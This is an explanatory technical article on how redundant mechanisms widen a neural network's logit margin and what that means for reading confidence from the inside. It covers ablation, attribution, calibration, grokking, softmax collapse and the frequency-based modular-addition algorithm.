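# Redundant mechanisms that widen a neural network's margin, and what they mean for reading its confidence from inside

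## What are margin, redundancy and confidence inside a network?

A neural network that classifies images or predicts the next word of a text scores every possible answer and normally outputs the one with the highest score. The margin is the gap between that score and the next highest. Often several parts of the network raise the same answer's score, though fewer would have been enough to put it first. This overlap is called redundancy, and it can mislead researchers studying the network from inside. If they remove one part and the answer stays the same, they may conclude that the part does nothing. Redundancy also widens the margin, and people tend to read a wide margin as confidence.

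Most work on the subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour.

### From scores to probabilities

The scores are logits. A language model computes one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out. If the logits are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, answer $i$ gets

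$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. The difference between two logits also equals the difference between their log probabilities, which is the reason *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives for analysing a model through logit differences.

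The most important logit difference is the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the strongest wrong answer. When the correct answer is unknown, the closest substitute is the highest logit minus the second highest. With only two possible answers, the margin $m$ determines the probability of the correct one, since softmax reduces to $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$.

| Margin | Odds for the correct answer | Probability | Cross-entropy loss |
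|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 403 to 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |

The last column is the quantity that training usually tries to reduce. Cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. It keeps falling as the margin grows and reaches zero at no finite margin, so a network can go on lowering its loss after it gets every training example right. (That fact matters for grokking, generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data.)

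With more than two answers, the formula gives only an upper bound on the correct answer's probability. If there are a hundred answers and the ninety-nine wrong ones all score 2 below the correct one, the margin is still 2, but the correct answer's probability is about 7%.

A margin can also grow without any new computation if the logit scale, the overall size of the logits, increases. Doubling every logit turns a margin of 2 into 4 and a probability of 0.88 into 0.982, but the top answer stays the same.

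A margin measures fairly directly how much disturbance an answer can withstand. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tested whether a model that had answered multiple-choice questions correctly would still do so when they were reworded. In one analysis of Alibaba's Qwen language models, the margin on the original question predicted which answers would fail, with an AUROC of 0.869 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). The paper treats the margin as "decision reserve" and warns against using it as an independent measure of competence.

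### The residual stream as a running sum

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks, from a dozen in small models to about a hundred in large ones. A block contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. Each head and feed-forward layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding, which is the vector the token started with, and everything that earlier layers added.

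After the last block, a normalisation step rescales the total to a standard size, and the unembedding matrix converts it into logits. Because the conversion is linear, a sum of vectors becomes a sum of numbers. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, write the margin between two labels as

$$m = \frac{w\cdot e + \sum_i w\cdot a_i + \sum_l w\cdot m_l}{\rho}.$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, $a_i$ is the output of head $i$, $m_l$ is the output of the feed-forward layer in block $l$, and $\rho$ is the size of the final vector. The direction $w$ points from the wrong label towards the correct one. Positive terms push towards the correct label, and negative terms push away from it.

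They applied this to Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, which had to label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" after seeing twelve examples. The average margin was 0.68, or odds of about two to one. Attention in the last six layers contributed +0.66, attention in the nine layers before them +0.14, and the late feed-forward layers −0.11. The full sum matched the model's own margin to within 0.045 on average. (The unit is the nat; one nat multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7.)

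Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, applied the same accounting to single feed-forward units and attention channels in eighteen models. The negative terms, which are contributions against the predicted token, added up to a median of seven times the net. With this much cancellation, a count of the "components behind an answer" depends heavily on the denominator. Oskin gets thousands when dividing by the absolute total and dozens when dividing by the net.

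The sum has two limits. First, it treats $\rho$ as a constant, although every component affects $\rho$. Normalisation divides out the length of the final vector, so a contribution that only stretches the vector doesn't change the logits but is still credited in the sum. *READ* (2026), a paper on video models, found that 32–44% of the readout direction received credit of this kind. Second, the sum describes the run that took place and does not reliably predict what would happen if a term were missing. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that changing one layer's output alters what all later layers compute, in non-linear ways.

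### Ways of taking a network apart

A mechanism is a component or group of components that computes something identifiable and adds to the logits. A circuit is a researcher's proposal about which components do a job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use "circuit" for a small subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model or at least recover much of its performance. They ran an automated search for circuits 75 times on five small language models, using a copying task with words grouped by how common they were. The search returned visibly different circuits, but in all except the smallest model, a core shared across most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Different circuits may therefore reflect the same mechanism, so counting circuits is a poor way to count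 redundant mechanisms.

Ablation means replacing a component's contribution with another value and measuring the effect. The replacement can be zero, noise, the component's average output, or its output on a different prompt. The choice can change the result. When Gao and Gao kept only the 67 heads of their circuit active at the final position and gave the rest their average output on ordinary text, the margin on one set of prompts dropped from +1.13 to −0.79, about the same as with a random set of heads. With replacement values from closely matched prompts, the same kind of test could distinguish the circuit from random heads. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of work, changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

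Joint ablation removes several components together. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao identified heads, called "readers", that look up the label belonging to the new sentence's class. Removing the most important single reader reduced the margin by 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers at once reduced it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed almost nothing.

Attribution divides an output among the components that produced it. The signed sum above is one version, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) and other papers call direct logit attribution. Its results can differ from those of ablation even when both are correct. The nine layers that contain the readers wrote only +0.14 of the margin directly, but ablating twenty readers removed 0.74. The readers pass much of what they find to later components, and direct attribution assigns the contribution to whichever component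 wrote last. Ablation can also miss a component's contribution, because other components may compensate for its absence (self-repair). *Position* (2026) lists unstated assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, including that an intervention does not activate dormant parallel circuits.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations to predict some property, such as whether the answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but does not show whether the network uses it. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) distinguishes probing, which measures a correlation, from swapping activations between runs, which intervenes on the computation.

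### Three kinds of overlap

"Redundant" can describe different arrangements. The simplest is a pair of exact copies. Suppose two components compute the same thing from the same input, each adds 3 to the margin, and nothing else affects it. Together they give a margin of 6. Either one alone gives 3, which still selects the right answer with a probability of 0.95. Because they are copies, they fail on the same inputs.

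*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two identical, separate paths to explain why circuit searches miss components. It sorts connections into AND gates (every input is necessary), OR gates (any input is enough) and ADDER gates (inputs contribute cumulatively). Corrupting one path of an OR gate changes little, so a search that corrupts parts of a healthy run can discard that path and keep the other. A search that restores parts of a corrupted run finds both paths, because restoring either one brings the answer back. The copies in the example above form an OR gate if we measure which answer wins, and an ADDER gate if we measure the margin. Removing one copy halves the margin without changing the answer, so a researcher who records only accuracy will see no effect.

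Different mechanisms can also overlap by each selecting the same answer. A spam filter might detect both a forged sender address and the typical wording of a scam. On a message with both, either detector would be enough, and the numbers could be the same as for the copies. Having both still helps, because the wording detector will catch a scam sent from a genuine address, which the address detector will miss.

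Some mechanisms are insufficient individually but sufficient together. Suppose another part of the network favours the wrong answer by 2, and two mechanisms each add 1.5 in favour of the right one. Either mechanism alone leaves the margin at −0.5 and the answer wrong, while both together raise it to +1. Neither is spare, because ablating either one flips the answer. Whether a mechanism is sufficient therefore depends as much on how strongly the rest of the network favours the wrong answer as on the mechanism itself. If nothing favoured the wrong answer, any positive contribution would be sufficient.

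Telling these arrangements apart takes experiments, and Gao and Gao tested whether the readers are copies. No head in Qwen3-4B directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. If the readers were copies, and there were many only because each was weak, amplifying a few should make up for removing the others. Removing seventeen of the twenty readers lost 0.89 nats on one set of prompts. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced the loss only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the other seventeen carry information that the three lack.

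In margin-building redundancy, several mechanisms support one answer when fewer would be enough to select it, and the rest mainly enlarge the margin. The mechanisms can be copies of one another or different mechanisms that agree. Oskin's counts suggest how much room there may be for such redundancy. In a twelve-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small, 53 components carried 90% of a typical prediction, but eight were enough to produce the same token with every other component at that position set to zero. However, the count of 53 is based on the token's own logit rather than its lead over the runner-up, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't by itself show that the extra components build margin.

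### Three things called confidence

A network's confidence usually means its output probability, the number that softmax assigns to the chosen answer. It can also mean an internal signal that predicts correctness, which a researcher might read with a probe. In chatbots, it can also mean the certainty that the model states in words, as in "I'm 90% sure".

A model's output probability, a probe's reading and the confidence the model writes down can disagree for simple mechanical reasons. Doubling the weights of the final unembedding doubles every logit, which in the two-answer case moves an output probability of 0.88 to 0.982. A probe on an earlier layer gives the same reading as before, because nothing upstream has changed. A written "90%" is a string of tokens with its own logits and margins, and nothing in the architecture ties it to the probability of the answer it describes.

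Calibration is the agreement between stated probability and frequency of being right: of the answers given 80%, 80% should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ answers into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ their average stated probability. If half the answers carry 90% and are right 80% of the time, and the other half carry 60% and are right 60% of the time, the error is 0.05. A low value is compatible with a useless signal. A model that attaches 70% to everything and is right 70% of the time scores a perfect zero, and its probabilities offer no help in picking out the mistakes.

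Redundancy matters for calibration because adding logits gives the right confidence only when the evidence behind them is independent. Suppose two mechanisms examine independent evidence, and each is right 88% of the time when it supports an answer. Starting from even odds, each justifies a margin of 2. When they agree, the margins add to 4, and the answers are right 98.2% of the time. If the second mechanism is instead a copy of the first, the margin is still 4 and softmax still returns 98.2%, but the answers are right only 88% of the time because the copy adds no evidence. The network would avoid this error if each copy contributed half as much to the margin, which training may or may not produce. Someone who sees only the margin of 4 cannot tell whether it reflects more evidence or the same evidence counted twice.

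## Why does training go on widening the margin after every answer is right?

Getting every training answer right does not end training, because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With two possible answers and a margin of $m$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln(1+e^{-m}).$$

Above a margin of about 3, the loss is almost equal to $e^{-m}$, so each extra nat of margin divides it by about 2.7. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) uses the same formula for any number of answers. There, $m$ is the log odds of the correct answer against all the wrong ones combined, which is never larger than the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong one.

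The slope of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $-1/(1+e^{m})$. It never reaches zero, so widening the margin always lowers the loss, but the benefit shrinks quickly. The slope is −1/2 at a margin of zero and about −1/22,000 at a margin of 10.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that a network can get every training example right and still have any loss between zero and that of a uniform guess. With 113 possible answers, a uniform guess has a loss of about 4.7.

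### Larger logits or another mechanism

One way to lower the remaining loss is to scale up the logits. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) prove in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that this always works once a network classifies its whole training set correctly. Every wrong logit is then below the correct one, so multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 widens every gap. Increasing the weights in the last layer is often enough to scale the logits this way.

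The other way to widen the margin is to add a mechanism that supports the same answers. Logits act as log odds, so adding them multiplies the odds. Suppose each mechanism is right about 99% of the time and gives its answer odds of 100 to 1. When two agree, the odds are 10,000 to 1 and the loss is about 0.0001. With three, the loss is about 0.000001.

This again assumes that the mechanisms draw on independent evidence. In a real network they often share inputs, so the assumption is unlikely to hold exactly.

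The two small losses also apply only to inputs on which all the mechanisms favour the right answer, and even independent mechanisms sometimes disagree. With two possible answers, the average loss over all inputs is about 0.056 for one mechanism, 0.015 for two and 0.0016 for three. Tripling a single mechanism's logits gives the same margin as three mechanisms on inputs it gets right, but raises its average loss from 0.056 to 0.137 because it becomes far more confident when it is wrong.

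Once a network answers every training example correctly, scaling up its logits doesn't raise the loss on any of them. Larger logits, an exact copy of an existing mechanism and a new independent mechanism can all lower the loss by the same amount. Which of these training produces depends partly on how large the weights for each must be.

### When weight decay makes a second mechanism cheaper

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Plain gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With this method, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss that is proportional to the squared weight norm (the overall size of the weights).

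Varma and colleagues model the cost of larger logits as follows. In a simple network with $k$ layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^k$. Making the logits $w$ times as large therefore multiplies the penalty by $w^{2/k}$. If $n$ equally good mechanisms with separate weights share the work, the total penalty is proportional to

$$n\left(\frac{w}{n}\right)^{2/k} = n^{1-2/k}\,w^{2/k}.$$

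With one layer, two mechanisms incur half the weight-decay penalty of one. With two layers the penalty is the same, and with three it is 26% higher for the pair. More generally, Varma and colleagues prove that when $k$ is below 2, weight decay splits the logits across all available circuits, with more coming from circuits that need less weight to produce the same logits. When $k$ is 2 or more, any circuit less efficient than the best contributes nothing.

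The theorem rules out redundancy in most deep networks only for circuits that produce identical logits on the training data, and different mechanisms usually don't. Suppose A is the right answer, and B and C are wrong. One mechanism puts A ahead of B by 3 and ahead of C by 1, while another puts A ahead of B by 1 and ahead of C by 3. Each gives a margin of 1 alone, but together they give a margin of 4. One mechanism alone would need logits four times as large to reach that margin. Even in a three-layer network, that would multiply its penalty by 2.5, while adding the second mechanism only doubles the total penalty.

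Adding a second mechanism can therefore be a more efficient way to widen the margin when it lowers the scores of wrong answers that the first leaves close behind the right one. This matters in modular addition, where the task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan cite a proof that, in one type of small network, the widest-margin solution uses every available frequency (the rate at which a mechanism turns numbers into angles on a circle).

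### What gradient descent converges to

Gradient descent favours wide margins even without weight decay. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove this for linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. Their theorem has several conditions. Some choice of weights must classify every training example correctly, the loss must have an exponential tail (as cross-entropy does), the steps must be small and of fixed size, and there must be no weight penalty. After $t$ steps, the weights are then

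$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}}\ln t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\ln t$. The weights grow without limit, while their direction settles on the one with the widest margin for its length.

The exponential tail explains the result. As the margins grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient, so training mostly improves the worst cases, though very slowly. Between a thousand steps and a million, the loss falls about a thousandfold, but the distance from the final direction only halves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this late phase as one in which the norm grows while the direction slowly rotates. Soudry and colleagues stress that the result is specific to gradient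 descent, and that adaptive optimisers such as Adam lead to a different bias.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the theory to networks with several layers. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its outputs by $c^k$ for some fixed $k$. Bias terms break this property, and transformers have it only approximately. To remove the effect of scale, Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin in the training set by the weight norm raised to the power $k$:

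$$\bar\gamma = \frac{m_{\min}}{\|\theta\|^{k}}.$$

Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training answer is right, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never falls, and it rises whenever the direction of the weights changes. The direction approaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but that point may not have the widest possible margin. For networks with the common ReLU activation, the proof covers only idealised training with infinitely small steps.

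Lyu and Li also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits. The normalised margin was still growing slowly after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell made the margin grow much faster.

### Grokking

Slow changes after a network has fitted its data can have large effects. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small tables of arithmetic and similar operations. Some networks fitted their training examples while still performing at chance on the rest, then reached perfect accuracy on those too much later in training. Networks with smaller training sets needed more training before this happened.

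An early explanation focused on the weight norm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, found that training loss was low at any sufficiently large norm, while test loss was low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can fit its data quickly but generalise only after weight decay has slowly shrunk those weights. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules.

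Varma and colleagues explain the delay in grokking as competition between two circuits. One memorises the training examples and forms quickly, while the other generalises and forms slowly but produces larger logits for the same weight norm. Weight decay gradually shifts weight from the memorising circuit to the generalising one. In a simulation, they represented the circuits as fixed lookup tables and trained only the strength of each. Grokking appeared when the generalising table was more efficient and slower to learn. The test loss never fell when the generalising table was less efficient, and it fell without a delay when both tables learned at the same speed.

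The theory also predicts a critical training set size at which memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient, because only the memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional example. Varma and colleagues took networks that had grokked and trained them further on sets well below that size, and test accuracy collapsed. Near the critical size, one network levelled off at 83% test accuracy.

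During the transition, both circuits support the right answer on training examples, although either kind could fit them alone. This redundancy widens the margin only on the training set. On a new input, the memorising circuit gives no useful support and may favour a wrong answer, so the training margin overstates the support for the network's answers on new inputs.

### Softmax collapse

Scaling up the logits eventually runs into the limits of computer arithmetic. In the standard 32-bit format, adding a number much smaller than $10^{-7}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. Computing softmax involves the sum $1 + e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin. Once the margin is large enough, this sum rounds to 1, and both the loss and the gradient on the correct logit become exactly zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. Barron and colleagues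 put the threshold at a margin of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit, and only 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format.

Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. Once the networks fit the training set, their updates increasingly pointed along the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 is perfect alignment). Moving the weights in that direction enlarges the logits without changing any prediction. The logits grew until softmax collapse stopped learning. With small training sets, this happened before test accuracy had improved at all.

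They tested the explanation with two changes. First, they replaced softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive logits, which avoids the rounding problem. Networks that had stayed at chance now grokked without weight decay, even as their weight norms rose substantially, so grokking does not require a falling norm. Second, they removed the part of each update that pointed along the weights. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without the usual period of fitting only the training data. This is good evidence that scaling up the logits was delaying a general solution.

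Barron and colleagues kept ordinary softmax and rewrote the calculation to avoid the rounding error. On a harder task, $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay, test accuracy under the standard calculation fell from 61% to 23% when the margin reached the 32-bit threshold. With the corrected calculation, accuracy rose to 85%.

### Changing the logits without changing the weights

Larger weights usually produce larger logits, so it was unclear which of the two delays grokking. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated them in small feed-forward networks that learned modular addition from 40% of possible pairs. After each training step, Truong rescaled the weights to hold their norm at a chosen value. Raising that norm by 15% from the value at which an unconstrained network had grokked increased the time to grok from 3,675 steps to 12,600 at modulus 59, and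 from 1,775 to 6,050 at modulus 97.

Truong then divided the logits by a fixed number, called a temperature, before computing the loss. This changes the logit scale without changing the weight norm. With the norm still 15% above baseline, a temperature of about 1.5 returned the logit scale to its baseline. This removed 83% of the added delay at modulus 59 and 89% at modulus 97. The time to fit the training set changed by at most 50 steps, so the temperature did not simply speed up all learning.

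Across twelve combinations of norm and temperature at each modulus, the logit scale explained about 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the grokking time. Adding the norm as a second predictor raised this by only one or two percentage points. This correlation is weaker evidence than the temperature test because Truong measured the logit scale at the moment of grokking, so the length of the delay may have affected the scale.

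Truong repeated the experiment with squared error, a loss that measures the distance of each output from a fixed target. A higher norm still delayed grokking, by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. But the targets largely fixed the size of the outputs, so the temperature barely changed the logit scale, and the delay had some other cause that Truong does not identify.

The estimates of 0.83 and 0.89 come from one kind of small network at two moduli. In a transformer, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 cut the grokking time from about 16,100 steps to 3,500, but the logits varied too erratically to estimate a recovered share. With the norm 25% above baseline, networks grokked after about 25,000 steps in 32-bit arithmetic, where the collapse rate was 31%, but did not grok within 60,000 steps in 64-bit. Rounding errors seem to have sped up grokking in this setting, which complicates the account of softmax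 collapse. Truong excluded the setting from the analysis.

### How much of the growth is scale?

In a homogeneous network, Lyu and Li's normalised margin separates the effect of weight scale from other changes. Suppose a two-layer network's smallest training margin grows from 2 to 12 while its weight norm doubles. Doubling the norm accounts for a factor of four, and the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from a change in the direction of the weights. That change may reflect a new mechanism or a better balance among existing ones. The normalised margin doesn't distinguish between these, so finding out requires experiments on the components, such as joint ablation.

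Without weight decay, most of the late growth in the margin probably comes from scaling up the weights. That fits the alignment that Prieto and colleagues measured and the theory for linear classifiers, in which the norm keeps growing as the direction settles. With weight decay, scaling up the weights eventually adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so further improvement has to come from changes in direction. New mechanisms are therefore most likely to contribute under weight decay.

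The final margin can depend on optimiser settings that have nothing to do with evidence for the answer. The Adam optimiser divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant, $\varepsilon$, so tiny gradients still produce full-sized steps until they shrink to about $\varepsilon$. Barron and colleagues show that, with weight decay, the margin levels off near $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. In their networks, lowering $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-16}$ raised the final margin from 17.9 to 36.8, while average test accuracy fell from 100% to 99%.

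A penalty on the logits can remove the incentive to keep widening the margin. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, show that in linear classifiers such a penalty gives each example a finite best logit, and training gathers the logits around it. If the squared logit has a weight of 0.1 in the loss and the classification loss has a weight of 0.9, the best logit is about 1.1. Once the logits are centered on that value, another mechanism can help only by making them more even or by letting other mechanisms shrink.

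Mechanisms can also develop while the loss hardly changes. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31 and examined a period they had chosen in advance. During that period, every training answer stayed right and the training loss varied by less than 8%, yet accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The share of hidden activity that depended only on the sum of the two inputs grew from about 0.02 to 0.12. They used an unusual training rule whose fixed-length steps keep the weights moving even when the gradient is tiny, so ordinary training may not show this pattern as clearly.

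## Why does a network use several frequencies when one gives the right answer?

When the modulus is prime, a network can add correctly with a single frequency, but some wrong answers then score almost as high as the right one. A second frequency ranks the wrong answers in a different order, so adding it can widen the gap a lot. Researchers can work this out in detail because they know the algorithm that small networks use.

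### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues found the algorithm by reverse-engineering a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113 from 30% of the possible pairs (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

The algorithm places the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ on a circle, like the hours on a clock. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. At frequency 1 the numbers go around the circle in order, and at frequency 5 each number is five places past the previous one. The embedding represents each angle by its cosine and sine.

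The attention and feed-forward layers then add the two angles. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, the cosine and sine of the sum are

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the circle takes care of the remainder.

The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of each candidate answer $c$:

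$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

For a given candidate, $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers, so this step is just a weighted sum. The contributions of all the frequencies add up to the logit:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_k A_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

The amplitude $A_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$. At the right answer, $a+b-c$ is 0 or $p$, so every cosine equals 1 and the logit is the sum of the amplitudes. If $p$ is prime, every cosine is below 1 at every wrong answer, so any one frequency is enough to identify the right answer.

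The transformer used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula, with fitted amplitudes, explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with the formula's values lowered the test loss from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed the part of the hidden layer's activity that carried the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than a uniform guess. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, and the frequencies differed between networks.

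### A worked example with thirteen numbers

When $p = 13$, adding 9 and 7 gives 16, which leaves a remainder of 3. At frequency 1, each step is 27.7 degrees, so 9 and 7 become 249 and 194 degrees. These add to 443 degrees, or 83 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of 3.

A wrong answer's score depends only on its distance from the right answer around the circle. The scores below use an amplitude of 1 for each frequency.

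| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 4 | −0.35 | −0.97 | −1.33 |
| 5 | −0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 6 | −0.97 | −0.35 | −1.33 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its immediate neighbours score 0.89, which leaves a margin of 0.11. Frequency 5 alone leaves the same margin, but its highest-scoring wrong answers are five places from the right one. Each frequency gives the other's highest-scoring wrong answers a score of −0.75, so using both widens the margin to 1.31.

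The gain in margin depends on which frequency is added to the first. A second copy of frequency 1 would only double the margin, to 0.23. Frequency 2 would raise it to 0.55, since it also gives a fairly high score to the immediate neighbours.

The next comparison holds the total amplitude at 10 and then removes one frequency.

| Network | Margin | Probability of the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
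| Frequency 1 with amplitude 10 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Frequencies 1 and 5 with amplitude 5 each | 6.56 | 0.994 | 100% |
| The two-frequency network after losing either one | 0.57 | 0.42 | 100% |

All three networks are right on all 169 input pairs. Ablating either frequency leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the loss from 0.006 to 0.87.

The ablated network is also less confident than the one built with frequency 1 alone, because its remaining frequency has only half the amplitude. Since ablation measures what is left of a network that relied on both frequencies, it can underestimate what one frequency would do in a network trained with that frequency alone.

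Frequency 1 alone could match the margin of 6.56 by scaling up the logits, but it would need an amplitude of about 57.

### Five frequencies at modulus 113

Neighbouring angles on the circle move closer together as the modulus grows. At modulus 113, one frequency with an amplitude of 1 leaves a margin of only 0.0015.

Nanda and colleagues show how the other frequencies help. Frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to the answer 8 places from the right one, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ is one short of 113, and 0.994 to the answer 16 places away. Frequency 35 rules out the first of these wrong answers by scoring it −0.990, but it gives the second 0.961. Frequency 52 lowers the second answer's total by scoring it about −0.65 (the paper prints −0.56).

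If all five frequencies have an amplitude of 1, the right answer scores 5 and the strongest wrong answer, at distance 16, scores 2.59, so the margin is 2.41. Without frequency 52, the margin drops to 0.76.

The trained network's loss of $2.4\times10^{-7}$ corresponds to log odds of about 15 for the right answer. Reaching a margin of 15 takes a total amplitude of about 31 with five equal frequencies, but about 9,700 with only one. Weight decay therefore strongly favors using more than one frequency.

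Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, and Nanda and colleagues conclude that all five are necessary. The network needs all five for a loss as low as $2.4\times10^{-7}$, but it may not need them all to give the right answer. Even if the loss rose a thousandfold, the right answer would still typically have a probability above 99.9%.

### How many frequencies does a wide margin take?

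McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give an estimate that depends on the modulus $n$. Suppose a network uses $m$ frequencies, drawn at random and all with an amplitude of 1. Choose two numbers between 0 and 1: $\delta$, which sets the size of the margin, and $\rho$, which sets how often the network should reach it. Their Theorem 4.7 says that if

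$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

then with probability at least $\rho$, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$.

With $\rho = 1/2$ and $\delta \approx 0.156$, the condition becomes $m > \ln n$. For modulus 113, $\ln n$ is 4.7, so five random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a margin above 0.78. The five that Nanda and colleagues found give a much larger margin, 2.41. Fourteen frequencies would meet the condition for a modulus of a million.

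Corollary 4.8 shows in general that a number of frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough for a margin that grows like $\log n$. Softmax then gives each wrong answer a probability that shrinks as a power of $n$.

The proof is partly heuristic. It replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak, and it assumes all frequencies have the same amplitude.

McCracken and colleagues tested the prediction on feed-forward networks and two kinds of transformer, using moduli from 3 to 4,999 that included primes, powers of two and other composite numbers. The number of frequencies the networks learned closely followed a logarithmic curve. This supports the predicted growth rate, although the theorem only establishes how many frequencies are enough, not why training should stop there.

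The frequencies their networks learn also seem to be better than a random selection. Among 100,000 training runs at modulus 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned frequencies 1 or 4. McCracken and colleagues explain that related frequencies raise the scores of the same wrong answers. In the example with thirteen numbers, adding frequency 2 to frequency 1 helps much less than adding frequency 5.

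McCracken and colleagues rarely found solutions with a single frequency, and those they found were at the edge of the range of training settings they searched. They call these solutions poor local minima because their margins are small. In one set of networks with a single hidden layer, those with one frequency had an average margin of 2.82, and those with more frequencies had wider margins.

Counting frequencies can miss some of the redundancy. Deeper networks learned fewer frequencies than shallow ones but had wider margins and lower losses. McCracken and colleagues suggest that the later layers repeat the first layer's computation, which would strengthen the right answer without adding a frequency.

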